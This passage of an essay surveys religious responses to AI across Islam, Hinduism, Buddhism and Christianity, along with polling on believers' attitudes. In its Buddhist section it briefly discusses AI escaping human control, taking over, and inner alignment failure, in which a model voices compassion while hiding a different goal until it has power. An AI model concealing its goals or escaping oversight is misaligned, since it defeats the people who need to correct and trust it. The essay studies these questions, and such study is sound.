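A Muslim jurist worried about AI escaping control could make a strong case for acting early, using the methods that AbuTaleb and colleagues describe. Life is one of the five things Islamic law protects, preventing harm comes before securing benefits, and the principle of blocking the means allows jurists to act before a danger is certain. Another jurist could answer that the same methods require a realistic understanding of the technology and give priority to definite harms. The second jurist might turn first to facial recognition, which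 China has used in persecuting its Uyghur Muslims. The two would disagree mostly about how likely AI is to escape control, a question that Islamic law leaves to people who know the facts.

Governments may also influence what Islamic bodies say. Fifty-three countries approved the *Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World* (ICESCO and SDAIA, 2026) in March 2025, and the academy's council reviewed it before passing its own resolution. ICESCO is an Islamic educational and cultural organisation, and SDAIA is the Saudi state's data and AI authority. SDAIA's job includes promoting AI, so it was unlikely to propose that anyone stop building it.

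At least one scholarly paper, *Answering Divine Love*, addresses superintelligence directly. In the Quran, the angels question God's decision to put humans on earth, and God shows them what he has taught Adam. Sunni commentators concluded that knowledge and stewardship set humans apart. The paper warns that a superintelligence would remove both distinctions. Drawing on the medieval mystic Ibn al-ʿArabī, it argues instead that what sets humans apart is their capacity to respond to God's love. This argument might console believers if a machine surpassed them, but it does not address whether they should let anyone build one.

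### A right to refuse AI

Yaqub Chaudhary, a visiting scholar at Cambridge, objects to the usual practice of asking religious thinkers what a good future with AI would look like, because asking it means accepting that AI is coming whether people want it or not. In *The Future and the Artificial*, Chaudhary (2024) argues that a positive future preserves "the option to say no" for individuals and whole communities, without disadvantaging those who refuse.

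He supports this with two episodes from the Quran's account of Moses. Pharaoh's sorcerers make ropes and staffs look like living snakes, which helps keep a tyrant in power. Chaudhary compares them to engineers who make software seem alive while hiding the data centres and low-paid workers behind it. Later, while Moses is away, a man called al-Samiri persuades the people to melt down their gold to make a calf that seems to moo, and they worship it. Chaudhary compares the gold to the books and art that companies turn into training data.

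Both stories are about deception, and they work best against people who exaggerate what AI is. They are less useful if the machine can do what its makers promise. His demand for a right to refuse does not depend on the stories, only on the premise that nobody should have to submit to a technology that serves someone else's power.

The right would be expensive to honour. A hospital would have to keep human staff for patients who would not deal with software. An employee who refused AI might work more slowly than her colleagues, who would have to make up the difference if her employer paid her the same. Most legal systems already accept some costs of this kind, for example when employers accommodate religious dress or days of rest, but they rarely guarantee "no disadvantage".

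A right to refuse is harder to apply to superintelligence than to a chatbot, because a machine that escapes human control would affect even people who chose not to use it. A country that refused to build one would still be exposed if its neighbour built one. The right would therefore have to be a right to stop others from building superintelligence, or at least to be asked first. That comes close to the public consent that the Statement on Superintelligence requires, though Chaudhary does not ask for a ban.

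AbuTaleb and colleagues consider it unrealistic to disengage from AI entirely. They want Muslim-majority societies to build their own computing centres and models, so they no longer depend on a few mostly American firms whose products carry Western and secular assumptions. Their plan would give Muslims more power over the technology, but any agreement to slow down would then have to include more developers.

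### Hinduism: welfare and spiritual growth

Hindus have no founder, creed or council that all of them accept. Gurus, lineages and temple organisations hold most of the authority. Chinmay Pandya helps to lead one such organisation, the All World Gayatri Pariwar, which his grandfather founded and which counts 100 million members. In *A Hindu Perspective on AI Risks and Opportunities*, Pandya (2024) proposes using AI "to enhance human welfare, promote sustainability, and advance spiritual evolution".

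Other Hindu writers are just as hopeful. Times of AI's *AI is a Friend, Not a Foe* reports that Brahmvihari Swami, a leader in the Hindu organisation BAPS, regards AI as a tool that magnifies human abilities and thinks fear of it leads to bad decisions. But he wants moral values rather than profit to guide its development.

In *Why Hindus Should be AI Optimists*, Katir (2026) takes the danger more seriously, accepting that malicious programming or misuse could annihilate humanity. He still thinks Hindus should be optimistic, because they believe in God and the Gods and in a divine purpose in life. Mohler also trusts God to preserve humanity, but that trust does not lead him to welcome AI. Hinduism Today, the magazine that published Katir's article, introduces AI as part of a "divinely guided evolution" towards inner realisation, a view that gives Hindus a reason to want more AI.

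This argument would justify too much. If divine guidance lies behind AI, it presumably also lies behind nuclear weapons, and few Hindus would conclude that the world needs more of them. Katir needs a way to distinguish inventions that serve a divine purpose from those people should resist. The Hindu ideal of ahimsa, or non-violence, could provide one, and it would count heavily against a machine that might kill everyone.

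Everyday AI has already caused problems for Hindus. Fenton and Shannahan cite reports that many Indians now take their questions to chatbots that imitate the god Krishna instead of to a guru, and that chatbots speaking in a divine voice have condoned violence. Catholic Answers could quickly change its chatbot priest because it owned the chatbot, but independent programmers built some of the best-known Krishna chatbots, so no temple could change those.

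### The Haridwar meeting

On 16 September 2025 Pandya hosted a conference called "Faith and Future: Integrating AI with Spirituality" at Dev Sanskriti Vishwavidyalaya, a university in the Hindu holy city of Haridwar. He organised it with the Future of Life Institute as a lead-up to the AI Impact Summit that India was to host in 2026. The guests included the speaker of the lower house of India's parliament, the chief minister and the governor of the state of Uttarakhand, and the head of the government's AI programme. Stuart Russell and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, also attended.

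Om Birla, the speaker of the lower house, opened the conference by saying that AI should serve humanity and must not become a tool for controlling human beings, according to Daily Excelsior's *AI must be rooted in spiritual wisdom for societal good*. He was concerned about people using AI to control others, which differs from the fear that nobody will control AI. Abhishek Singh, who heads the government's AI programme, called AI a manifestation of dharma, the duty that upholds the order of the world, in a speech posted by the Indian Institute of Public Administration (IIPA). According to the Governor of Uttarakhand's *Governor Participates in Valedictory Session of International Conference* (2025), the governor told the closing session that the coming era belongs to AI.

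Four days earlier in Rome, Russell had helped draft the appeal against developing superintelligence. The Haridwar meeting is not known to have produced a similar demand. All World Gayatri Pariwar's *Pre Summit Event AI Impact Summit 2026 Dev Sanskriti Vishwavidyalya* gives the meeting's goal as ensuring that AI benefits everyone, guided by principles such as compassion and honesty. The Rome drafters had presented themselves as independent, while the Haridwar hosts shared a stage with politicians who were about to welcome the AI industry to New Delhi.

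The university followed up the meeting with a 55-minute session at the summit itself on 20 February 2026. Dev Sanskriti Vishwavidyalaya's *AI for Democracy* describes the session. But no major Hindu organisation appears to have taken a position on superintelligence or the risk of extinction.

### Buddhism: attention and craving

The Buddha taught that suffering comes from craving and that people can end it by training their minds. A Buddhist may therefore object to a technology that strengthens craving even if it works perfectly and nobody misuses it.

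Peter Hershock, a Buddhist philosopher in Honolulu, argues in *A Buddhist Perspective on AI* (2025) that someone who cannot direct her own attention cannot freely form her own intentions. He describes how online platforms compete for people's attention and collect data about what matters to them. Algorithms use the data to predict what people will want and then to influence it, and what people do next produces more data. In Buddhist teaching, a person's values and intentions make up her karma, which determines how her life goes. A platform can therefore affect what kind of person she becomes without forcing her to do anything.

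Hershock calls this an existential risk of the attention economy, meaning a threat to human freedom rather than extinction. He has also given a talk titled "Existential Risk or Evolutionary Opportunity?", which appears in American University's *Peter D. Hershock, East-West Center*. He argues from Buddhist psychology rather than from studies of users, so he leaves open how strong the effect is and whether some people resist it better than others.

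Hershock also has an unusual objection to alignment. While Leo asks whose values AI should follow, Hershock doubts that anyone's values are good enough yet. In Religion News Service's *A new group of Buddhist technologists is working to shape the future of AI* (2025), he said that, from a Buddhist perspective, aligning AI with human interests is "the worst thing possible", and pointed to war, hunger and domestic violence. A system that gave people exactly what they wanted would also amplify their conflicts. He is right that obedience is not enough. But people cannot postpone alignment until they are wise, because companies are building the systems now, and a powerful AI system that ignored human interests could be worse than one that served imperfect ones.

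Hershock helped found the Buddhism & AI Initiative, which launched publicly in August 2025 with money from the Future of Life Institute. Its organisers interviewed more than 100 Buddhist teachers, researchers and technologists, and report in *What 100+ Buddhists Think About AI* that all of them expressed some concern, often that AI would amplify greed, hatred and delusion, which Buddhists regard as the roots of suffering. A few also feared that AI would take over. One meditation teacher, who is also a neuroscientist, thought it likely that AI models would gradually gain power over people, and a Zen priest worried that they would have "their own agendas".

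The organisers say they spoke mainly to English speakers and to people already interested in technology, so the interviews cannot show what most Buddhists think. Travagnin (2026) finds in *Should Buddhists Understand AI as "Upāya" or "Kalyāṇamitra"?* that monks, nuns and lay Buddhists in East Asia have embraced AI pragmatically, mostly as ordinary users.

### Enlighten superintelligence or refuse it

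Some Buddhists would rather give superintelligence good intentions than prevent it. Thomas Doctor, who directs the Center for the Study of Apparent Selves, a research institute in Nepal, starts from the bodhisattva vow, a promise to seek awakening for the sake of all sentient life. He and his colleagues believe that care drives intelligence, and he suggests that an AI trained on its own version of the vow could pursue superintelligence altruistically. An AI researcher at 84000, a group that translates Buddhist scriptures, similarly hopes that its texts could help guide superintelligence towards the well-being of all life, according to the group's *Bridging Buddhist Wisdom and AI Ethics*.

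The difficulty is that a model can learn to produce compassionate sentences without acquiring a compassionate goal, which is the inner alignment failure that Peters describes. Its developers may not be able to tell the difference until it has the power to act. A human novice may also recite a vow insincerely, but her teachers get to know her over years, and she could not take over the world if they misjudged her. Chris Scammell, who leads the Initiative and used to work at an AI safety company, told Religion News Service that he was unsure whether building and enlightening a superintelligence was the way to a better future.

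A Buddhist monk responding to Leo's encyclical takes the opposite view from Doctor's. In passages quoted on the SuttaCentral forum, he traces the whole AI project to *vibhavataṇhā*, which he translates as the "craving for annihilation". He believes the field is obsessed with building a machine to destroy and replace humanity. He calls regulation "a fig leaf" and rejects the claim that AI is inevitable as "the logic of an abuser".

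He is one of the few religious writers to connect a central doctrine of their tradition directly with human extinction. But in early Buddhist texts the term usually means a craving for one's own non-existence, and most AI developers say they want to live, some of them forever. The charge fits people who would welcome a successor species much better than engineers who think, perhaps wrongly, that they can keep AI under control.

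No major Buddhist institution appears to have taken either side. In July 2024 the president of the World Fellowship of Buddhists signed an AI ethics pledge in Hiroshima, along with Shinto and other leaders. According to SpaceDaily, the signatories agree that AI must not discriminate and that someone must always take responsibility for what a machine does. The Dalai Lama hosted a dialogue on minds, AI and ethics in October 2025. He does not speak for all Buddhists, and he is not known to have called for a limit on superintelligence.

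### Does central authority make the difference?

Scammell writes in *The Buddhism & AI Initiative* that Buddhism is highly decentralised and less well equipped than the Catholic Church to take part in global talks on AI governance. A computer scientist told the Initiative in 2025 that if the pope said more Catholics should learn about AI, "AI would change overnight". Pope Leo published an encyclical on AI the following May, but AI companies continued to release new models.

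Central authority seems to make it easier to issue a prominent statement. None of the four traditions has produced a text on AI with the reach of Leo's letter, and none has an institutional position on existential risk. However, part of the Church's advantage is that it employs people to work on policy. Scammell told Religion News Service that many Buddhists have little experience of dealing with policy professionals. Buddhists could hire such professionals without having a central authority, much as the self-governing churches of the Southern Baptist Convention pay for a commission on public policy.

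A central body may also use its authority to approve of AI. The fiqh academy, which can address Muslims in dozens of countries, told them that AI is permissible by default. Southern Baptists have never passed a resolution against superintelligence. Both groups could have objected collectively but chose to say something milder.

Small communities can be quick to restrict what their own members do. Sapir's *Jewish Technophobia* reports that in 1529, about 30 years after Salonika got its first printing press, the city's rabbis forbade Jews to print anything without the permission of six rabbis, and threatened offenders with a ban. It adds that printing flourished anyway, partly because many Jews saw how useful it was. Kalman sees an advantage in Judaism's small size and decentralisation. The Berkman Klein Center's *14 mostly Jewish thoughts on the Pope's AI Encyclical* (2026) quotes him as saying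 that they allow for "lots of little experiments with AI theology and AI policy". A synagogue can try a rule about chatbots in its school and drop it if it fails, but superintelligence would affect its members whatever rule they adopted.

Politics may explain the lack of organised opposition better than decentralisation does. Scammell estimates that about half of the world's 600 million Buddhists live in China, where the state supervises religious bodies and wants to lead the world in AI. Indian ministers were closely involved in the Haridwar meeting, and a Saudi agency was closely involved in the Riyadh Charter. A religious leader who depends on such a government has good reason not to oppose its plans, whether he leads one temple or a worldwide council.

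Buddhism is decentralised, and a group called Engaged Buddhists for Responsible AI hopes to test what such a religion can do. Jundo's post *Engaged Buddhists for Responsible AI*, on a Zen community's forum, reproduces the group's plans, which include a joint statement by Buddhist communities around the world. Juewei Shi, a Buddhist nun who once developed AI for Singapore's government, sees no immediate need for a single defining document. "We in Buddhism really believe in the pause," she told Religion News Service, by which she meant pausing to watch what is happening without being swept along, rather than halting AI development.

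## What surveys show about believers' views of AI

Statements by popes, rabbis and monks are weak evidence of what ordinary believers think. To find out whether religious people worry about AI more than others do, pollsters have to ask both groups the same question and adjust for differences in age, education and politics. Few have done this, mostly in the United States. The most useful American comparison found religious people slightly more worried than others but no more opposed to developing AI.

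### The general level of worry

In late June 2026 Pew Research Center (2026), a nonpartisan polling organisation, asked 3,488 American adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. Fifty-two percent were more concerned than excited, 9 percent were more excited than concerned, and 37 percent felt both equally, with a margin of error of 1.8 points. The share who were more concerned than excited had been 37 percent in 2021, and Pew found that almost all of the increase came between 2022 and 2023, in the months after ChatGPT appeared.

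Pew ran the 2026 survey four weeks after Pope Leo presented his encyclical. Concern about AI was 2 points higher than a year earlier, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Catholics may still have become more concerned, because they make up about a fifth of American adults, and a 10-point rise among them would have raised the national figure by only 2 points.

American churchgoers are older than average, but age should now explain very little of any difference between a congregation's worry about AI and the national figure. In 2021 worry rose steadily with age, from 31 percent of adults under 30 to 43 percent of those 65 and over. Pew Research Center's *Young adults' worry over AI continues to climb* shows that this is no longer true. In 2026, 55 percent of adults under 30 were worried, compared with 47 percent of those aged 50 to 64 and 59 percent of those 65 and over. If religion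 made no difference, even a congregation made up entirely of people 65 and over would be only 7 points more worried than the country as a whole, and most congregations are much more mixed in age.

Political party accounts for even less of this general worry. *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026) reports that Pew found this worry among 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats in June 2025.

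The parties differ, however, on who should control AI. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 74 percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. Two years earlier, under a Democratic president, 70 percent of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats had said the same. White evangelicals mostly vote Republican, so a poll that found them unusually trusting of the government's AI policy might only reflect their politics.

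### What Protestant churchgoers worry about

Lifeway Research, which belongs to the Southern Baptists' publishing arm, surveyed churchgoers and pastors separately in September 2025. *Protestant Churchgoer Views On Artificial Intelligence* covers 1,200 members of an online panel who attend a Protestant church at least once a month. Of these, 61 percent agreed with the statement "I am concerned about AI's influence on Christianity", about half of them strongly. Another 28 percent disagreed, and 11 percent were not sure.

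Lifeway also asked about four beliefs: that the Bible is the highest authority, that it is very important to encourage non-Christians to trust in Jesus, that only his death could remove the penalty for sin, and that only those who trust in him alone receive salvation. It counts people who strongly agree with all four as having evangelical beliefs. Of the churchgoers with evangelical beliefs, 67 percent were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity, compared with 55 percent of the others.

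Lifeway does not give the size of the two groups, but its percentages imply it. The overall figure of 61 lies halfway between 67 and 55, so each group must have about 600 people. For two random samples of that size, the margin of error on the difference is

1.96 × √(0.67 × 0.33 / 600 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 600) ≈ 0.055, or 5.5 points.

Lifeway weighted its answers, which makes them a little less precise, so a margin of about 6 points is more realistic. The 12-point gap is twice that, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. Lifeway also rounds its percentages, so one group could have as few as 500 people and the other 700, but this hardly changes the margin.

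The calculation treats the panel as a random sample. Lifeway used quotas to match the panel to Protestant churchgoers on traits such as age, sex and region, but people who join online panels may be more comfortable with technology than those who don't. If so, the survey probably understates worry in both groups.

Education and region may explain part of the 12-point gap. Churchgoers with some college education were more concerned than those with a bachelor's degree (67 percent versus 56 percent), and Southerners were more concerned than Midwesterners. But if the share of graduates were 20 points lower among people with evangelical beliefs, an 11-point difference in concern between graduates and others would account for only about 2 points of the gap.

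The difference in attitude between people with evangelical beliefs and others is probably real. Some people tend to agree with any statement a pollster gives them, which would make them more likely both to meet Lifeway's definition of evangelical beliefs and to say they were concerned. But 40 percent of people with evangelical beliefs agreed that they saw nothing wrong with a pastor using AI to prepare sermons, compared with 49 percent of others. A habit of agreeing cannot explain both this result and the greater concern.

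It is less clear what these churchgoers were worried about. Even without superintelligence, AI might influence Christianity by filling the internet with false teaching, drawing people away from church or posing as God. The 61 percent also can't be compared with Pew's 52 percent to show that churchgoers worry more. Pew asked about daily life and offered different answers, and an atheist could fear AI without caring how it affects Christianity.

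Only 42 percent of churchgoers would value a sermon on how biblical principles apply to AI, so at least 19 percent were concerned about AI but did not say they wanted one. People over 65 were among the least likely to say they were not concerned, but only a third of them wanted the sermon, compared with 53 percent of those aged 30 to 49. A pastor with an elderly congregation may therefore hear many worries about AI but few requests to preach on it.

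### What pastors worry about

For *Pastors' Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lifeway Research telephoned 1,003 senior pastors, randomly sampled from a list of all Protestant churches. The margin of error was 3.3 percentage points. The pastors heard six possible concerns about using AI in ministry and could choose as many as they liked.

| Concern about using AI in ministry | Pastors who share it |
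|---|---|
| AI-generated content must be edited because it may contain errors | 84% |
| It is hard to ensure that AI uses only reliable sources | 81% |
| The programming may be biased | 76% |
| Users do not disclose that AI helped them | 62% |
| AI content drawn from other sources is plagiarism | 59% |
| God has always shared his Word through people, and AI isn't a person | 55% |

The most common concerns were ones that people in secular workplaces might share. The most theological concern came last, although more than half the pastors chose it. Evangelical pastors chose it more often than mainline pastors, 58 percent to 51 percent. Mainline pastors lead the older and generally more liberal Protestant denominations. Baptist pastors chose it most often, at 66 percent. Mainline pastors were more worried than evangelicals about plagiarism.

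The order of these objections matters because better software could remove some of them. A pastor who avoids AI because of its mistakes may start using it once they become rare, while one who believes that God speaks only through people has no reason to. None of the six options concerned jobs, weapons or loss of control, so the results do not show how many pastors worry about those.

In the same survey, 42 percent of pastors said they used AI for ministry, most of them experimentally. Another 18 percent were intentionally avoiding it. That share was 24 percent among Lutherans and 20 percent among Baptists, but 8 percent among pastors in the Holiness movement, which grew out of Methodism. The rest were mostly ignoring AI or waiting for better examples. In Christianity Today's *Young, Educated, and Urban Pastors Are Most Likely to Use AI* (2026), Scott McConnell, who directs Lifeway Research,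 called this "a typical spread of technology adoption". Young pastors and those in cities were more likely to use AI, as they might be with any new software, which supports his view.

### Are believers more worried than nonbelievers?

The American Bible Society, a Christian charity that promotes Bible reading, surveys the American public, so it can compare believers with others. Its 2024 study questioned 2,506 adults, according to Christian Today's *Practising Christians more sceptical of artificial intelligence*. The society's *New Study Indicates More Fear than Hope in Regard to Artificial Intelligence* reports that practising Christians were more concerned about AI than the general public and more likely to expect its harms to outweigh its benefits. The same was true of people who engage with scripture, which the society defines as reading the Bible often and letting it shape their lives.

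In the society's January 2026 survey of 2,649 adults, described in K-LOVE's *New Data* (2026), people who engage with scripture were more optimistic about the benefits of AI than those who do not, which is quite different from the 2024 result. Both results could be true of the same people, since someone may expect AI to do a great deal of good and even more harm. But at the least, the 2024 finding is no longer a reliable guide to what devout Christians think.

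Neither of these comparisons accounts for the other ways in which believers differ from nonbelievers. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025) accounted for most of these differences in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*. They surveyed 1,330 American adults in May 2024 and asked how worried they were about eight possible results of AI, such as faked election videos, robot carers and machines that become conscious. They then used regression, which estimates the effect of one characteristic while holding others constant, in this case sex, race, education, income and party.

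Each extra point of religiosity went with 0.08 points more worry, both measured on seven-point scales. The most religious people were therefore about half a point more worried than the least religious. This effect is small, but chance is unlikely to explain it. By comparison, women were about a quarter of a point more worried than men.

Religiosity had no detectable effect on whether people supported further development of AI or thought its benefits outweighed its risks. However, people who had used a tool such as ChatGPT were much more supportive of development. If these results still hold, a denomination campaigning against advanced AI could expect its members to share its unease but would still have to persuade them to oppose the technology.

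The true effect of religion on worry about AI could be larger or smaller than Palm and colleagues estimate. Their estimate may be too high because their model leaves out age. Religious people were older than average, and older people were more worried at the time, so age may explain some of the effect. The estimate may also be too low, because the model controls for trust in science and belief in caution, which religion may influence. If a church teaches its members to be wary of scientific progress, and this makes them worry about AI, the model attributes their worry to wariness instead of religion.

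Research on students gives mixed results. Palm and colleagues cite a study by Kozak and Fel in which strongly religious Polish students were more likely to fear AI. *How sociodemographic factors relate to trust in artificial intelligence among students*, which covers Poland and the United Kingdom, links greater religiosity with more trust in AI. A student can trust a chatbot's answers and still fear what AI will do to her career. Barna's *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* describes a similar mix of trust and fear among American Christians. Religious people may appear more or less hostile to AI depending on whether researchers ask about trust or fear.

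Evidence on other religions is very thin. *My Boss the Computer* (Mantello, Ho and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 1,015 students from 48 countries at an international university in Japan about AI that reads workers' emotions and helps manage them. Muslim students had the most negative attitude, with an estimated effect of −0.16, compared with −0.10 for Christians and −0.05 for Buddhists. But each estimate was uncertain by about 0.1 in either direction, so the study cannot reliably rank the three religions. The students answered in 2020, before ChatGPT, and people who go abroad to study in Japan are hardly typical of their religions.

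### Extinction, bans and regulation

Many polls ask about the dangers of AI, but results by religion are hard to find. For example, *AI Crosstabs* (2026), from AIPI, a think tank that polls on AI policy, breaks down the answers of 1,007 likely voters by sex, party, race, education, age and 2024 vote, but not by religion. There may be no published poll that shows how believers and nonbelievers differ on the risk of extinction from AI or on a ban on superintelligence.

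Sample size is part of the reason. A poll of about 1,000 Americans would include perhaps 20 Jews and 10 Muslims, and the margin of error for 20 people is about 22 points. But it would include around 200 Catholics and slightly more evangelicals, enough to detect a large difference between them. Pollsters could report on the main Christian groups if they thought religion mattered to the subject.

Polling on Catholics' views of AI is poor, though Pope Leo's encyclical makes them an obvious group to ask. ACS Technologies, which sells software to churches, surveyed 1,500 people in March 2026, about 315 of them Catholic. It asked about AI in the church and whether people trusted AI to tell the truth. The survey could not measure the encyclical's effect because Leo published it two months later.

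The closest evidence on bans concerns AI systems that could have feelings or other experiences. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) found that more religious members of the public were more likely to support regulating such systems now, and to support banning them. This held after allowing for age, sex, political views and use of AI. By contrast, more religious AI researchers were more likely than their less religious colleagues to agree that governments should encourage such systems.

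People who support banning conscious machines may not support banning superintelligence. They might object to conscious machines because they believe only God can make a soul, or because the machines could suffer. Neither reason applies to a system that is dangerous but not conscious. A believer who is sure that machines can never be conscious might also support the ban in a survey and never think about it again, because he doesn't expect to give anything up.

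Believers' views on ordinary AI regulation probably resemble everyone else's. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 63 percent of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and only 2 percent too slowly, so Leo's call for a slower pace had majority support before he published it. The Institute for Family Studies (2026), a research group that promotes marriage and family life, polled voters three times in 2025 on pre-emption, a federal law that would override state AI laws, and reports overwhelming opposition among voters of both parties. Most religious voters presumably oppose pre-emption too, but so do most other voters, so this does not show that religion influences their view.

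An international treaty like the one the Rome appeal proposed is more divisive. In a May 2026 poll reported in Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation*, 51 percent of voters wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, and 49 percent wanted it to act independently. Six in ten Democrats preferred coordination, while six in ten Republicans preferred independence. An evangelical leader who campaigned for a treaty might therefore meet resistance from his own congregation that has little to do with theology.

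### Would believers take advice from AI?

Americans have much more definite views on AI in religion than on AI in general. Church Times' *Most Americans in survey reject AI in matters of heart and soul* (2025) reports that 73 percent of the roughly 5,000 adults in a 2025 Pew survey wanted AI kept out of religious advice entirely. Most welcomed its use for forecasting the weather or detecting fraud. Similarly, only 14 percent of respondents to the American Bible Society's 2026 survey agreed that AI could help them understand the Bible.

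These figures describe the whole public, so the 73 percent doesn't measure religious objection. A devout Baptist may want AI kept out of matters of faith because he considers them sacred, while an atheist may give the same answer because she thinks nobody should give advice about faith.

Some psychologists have argued that religion makes people more willing to take AI's advice. In *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, Karataş and Cutright (2023) prompted some participants to think about God, then offered recommendations from a person or an AI system. Duke University's Fuqua School of Business reports in *Research Suggests Thinking About God Makes People More Likely to Trust AI* that those who had thought about God were more open to AI's suggestions on films, financial products, dental treatment and romantic partners. The researchers suggested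 that thinking about God makes people feel small and reminds them that humans make mistakes, which weakens their preference for human advisers. They also found support in data from 21 countries on people who let software manage their investments.

In *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024) repeated the five experiments that had taken place online, following the original procedures closely. The correlations were around 0.03 or less, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and none differed reliably from zero. FORRT's entry in a database of repeated studies, *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, lists the attempt as a failure.

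In *Reply to Moore et al*, Karataş and Cutright (2024) answered that the effect depends on whether participants follow the instructions and on what they already think of AI. They may be right, and Moore and colleagues did not repeat the three other experiments. But if the effect disappears when participants are careless or already have opinions about AI, it is unlikely to matter much in a congregation, where people don't always pay attention and most have already heard of ChatGPT.

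There is better evidence that religious people ask AI for moral advice more often than others do. For *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, Zheng, Law and colleagues (2026) published their plans in advance, then surveyed 695 Americans in two studies in 2025. They asked how often people prayed, attended services and sought moral advice from a chatbot. The correlation between religious practice and seeking this advice was 0.31 in the first study and 0.33 in the second, and it remained after they controlled for age, education, income and politics.

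A correlation of that size means religious practice accounts for about a tenth of the variation in how often people ask chatbots for moral advice. The link seems to exist mainly because religious people seek moral advice from more people in general, including family and friends. This habit accounted for about four fifths of the link in the first study and about two thirds in the second. People who thought of chatbots as trusted moral authorities also asked them more often, which explained a smaller part of the link.

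Some of the correlation may come from the questionnaire itself. People rated how often they prayed, attended church and consulted chatbots on the same scale, from "never" to "once a day or more". Anyone who tends to choose high numbers would seem both more religious and keener on chatbots. When the researchers instead asked people how religious they considered themselves, on a different kind of scale, the correlations were weaker but still positive, at 0.21 and 0.27. Nothing in either study suggests that religious people avoid AI's moral advice.

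This is awkward for clergy who want to keep AI out of moral and spiritual life. Churches teach people to look for guidance outside themselves, and some members now also look to chatbots for it. The believers most likely to hear a sermon against AI's moral authority may also be among those most likely to have consulted AI.

### Does automation make people less religious?

Religious people might also be more wary of AI because people who are comfortable with it tend to lose their religion. *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* (Jackson, Yam and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies that looked for this pattern. The first compared 68 countries from 2006 to 2019. In countries with many industrial robots, the share of people who called religion important in their daily lives fell by about 3 percent per decade, while in countries with few robots it hardly changed. The researchers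 allowed for wealth, population, mobile phones and access to electricity. They found a similar pattern across 110 American metropolitan areas.

Countries and cities differ in many ways that are hard to measure, so studies of individuals are more useful. The largest followed 69,021 New Zealanders for up to 11 years. The odds of believing in God were 45 percent lower for people whose jobs involved substantially more "AI exposure" than average. But the researchers estimated this exposure from how important programming was in each occupation, and programmers may have been less religious before they chose the job. When the researchers compared the same person at different times, the odds of belief were only about 2 percent lower when exposure was greater. This comparison is better evidence of how the work itself affects faith, and it suggests a much smaller effect.

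In a three-week study of 238 workers at an Indonesian factory that was introducing AI, those with more exposure to it were less religious a little later, even allowing for how religious they had been at the start. The study was small, and too short to show a lasting loss of faith.

The fifth study was an experiment with 1,400 people. Some read about advances in AI, such as ChatGPT, and others about equally impressive advances in science. Those who read about AI were more likely to say the advances had weakened their religious conviction. But people may not know what affects their faith, and a feeling reported minutes after reading three paragraphs may not last.

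Jackson and colleagues also found that religious people were less favourable towards automation than nonreligious people, even after accounting for their views of science. They suggest that religious people may feel more threatened by automation, or that people who like automation may be more likely to leave religion. If the second explanation is right, congregations would become more suspicious of AI on average as people who like it leave, even if nobody who stays changes their mind.

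## Who uses AI despite objecting and who refuses it

Most clergy who worry about AI use it anyway. The clearest refusals come from small communities that had strict rules about technology long before ChatGPT, and even there many members have found ways around the rules.

### The case for using AI

Around 4,000 American congregations close each year, according to Deseret News, a newspaper owned by the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. Some of those that stay open have no pastor and rely on ordinary members to lead them, and AI can give these members theological background they never had a chance to study. Pastors told the newspaper that they use AI for bulletins, scheduling and routine emails and spend the time they save on hospital visits.

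AI also gives people access to texts that few could reach before. When Matthew Harvey Sanders, a former Canadian infantry officer, was thinking of becoming a Catholic, the priests were too busy to discuss his many doubts. His company, Longbeard, now runs Magisterium AI, a chatbot that draws on nearly 30,000 Catholic works. Its robotic scanners in Rome can each scan about 1,800 pages an hour, and 15 minutes after a book is scanned, anyone can ask the chatbot about it in any language. The users, mostly priests and other church leaders, live in 185 countries. Sanders says the Church has never objected to the project, though it has no official agreement with him.

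Believers build their own chatbots partly because general-purpose ones are vague about faith. Gloo, a company that sells technology to churches, put more than 1,200 questions to leading AI models and had another model score the answers. Some models scored above 80 out of 100 on finance and health, but the average score on faith was 48. The models tended to call God a "higher power" and prayer "mindfulness". Gloo has a commercial reason to find fault with secular models, and atheists might prefer the vague answers.

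The makers of religious tools disagree about what AI should do. In 2025 members of Chabad, a Hasidic movement known for its outreach to other Jews, asked the computer scientist Moshe Koppel to build a chatbot that answers questions from rabbinic literature. Koppel says the chatbot, Rav Dicta, is mainly for study and must not replace a living rabbi (NEWSru.co.il, *В хасидских общинах США ведется дискуссия о допустимости использования ИИ*, 2026). Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts, uses AI to help people find and read them but refuses to build anything that speaks like a rabbi. Its chief product officer told eJewishPhilanthropy that his reaction was "We're running in the other direction" when he saw a "Maimonides bot" giving opinions on stem cells.

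The most challenging argument for using AI is that poorer institutions lose more by refusing it. DeLashmutt (2026), who teaches at a seminary in New York, made this argument in *The AI ethics debate looks different from Manila*, written from a conference of Anglican colleges there. He warned that principled resistance can become "a luxury good". Universities like those he knows in North America have large libraries and plenty of staff, so they lose little by refusing AI. A poorer college may lose its only way to translate a textbook or tutor a student who has fallen behind. A Kenyan colleague told him that what one person sees as a shortcut may be another person's only path.

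Before the conference, the organisers surveyed 30 college leaders from 12 countries. DeLashmutt reports in Religion News Service that 24 of the 30 institutions already used AI in teaching and learning, and 20 encouraged students to use it with guidance. North Americans worried more about the environment and the nature of education, while leaders from poorer countries more often mentioned cost and access. Nearly half the respondents came from India, and a sample of 30 is too small for precise estimates.

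DeLashmutt has a good reply to anyone who wants every college to give up AI, but a weaker one to a rich college that refuses only for itself, because a seminary in New York that stops using AI takes nothing from a college in Chennai. None of the benefits he describes requires superintelligence. A college that comes to depend on AI may also have to pay whatever a foreign company charges, and he concedes that expensive subscriptions could deepen inequality.

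### What pastors do and what they fear

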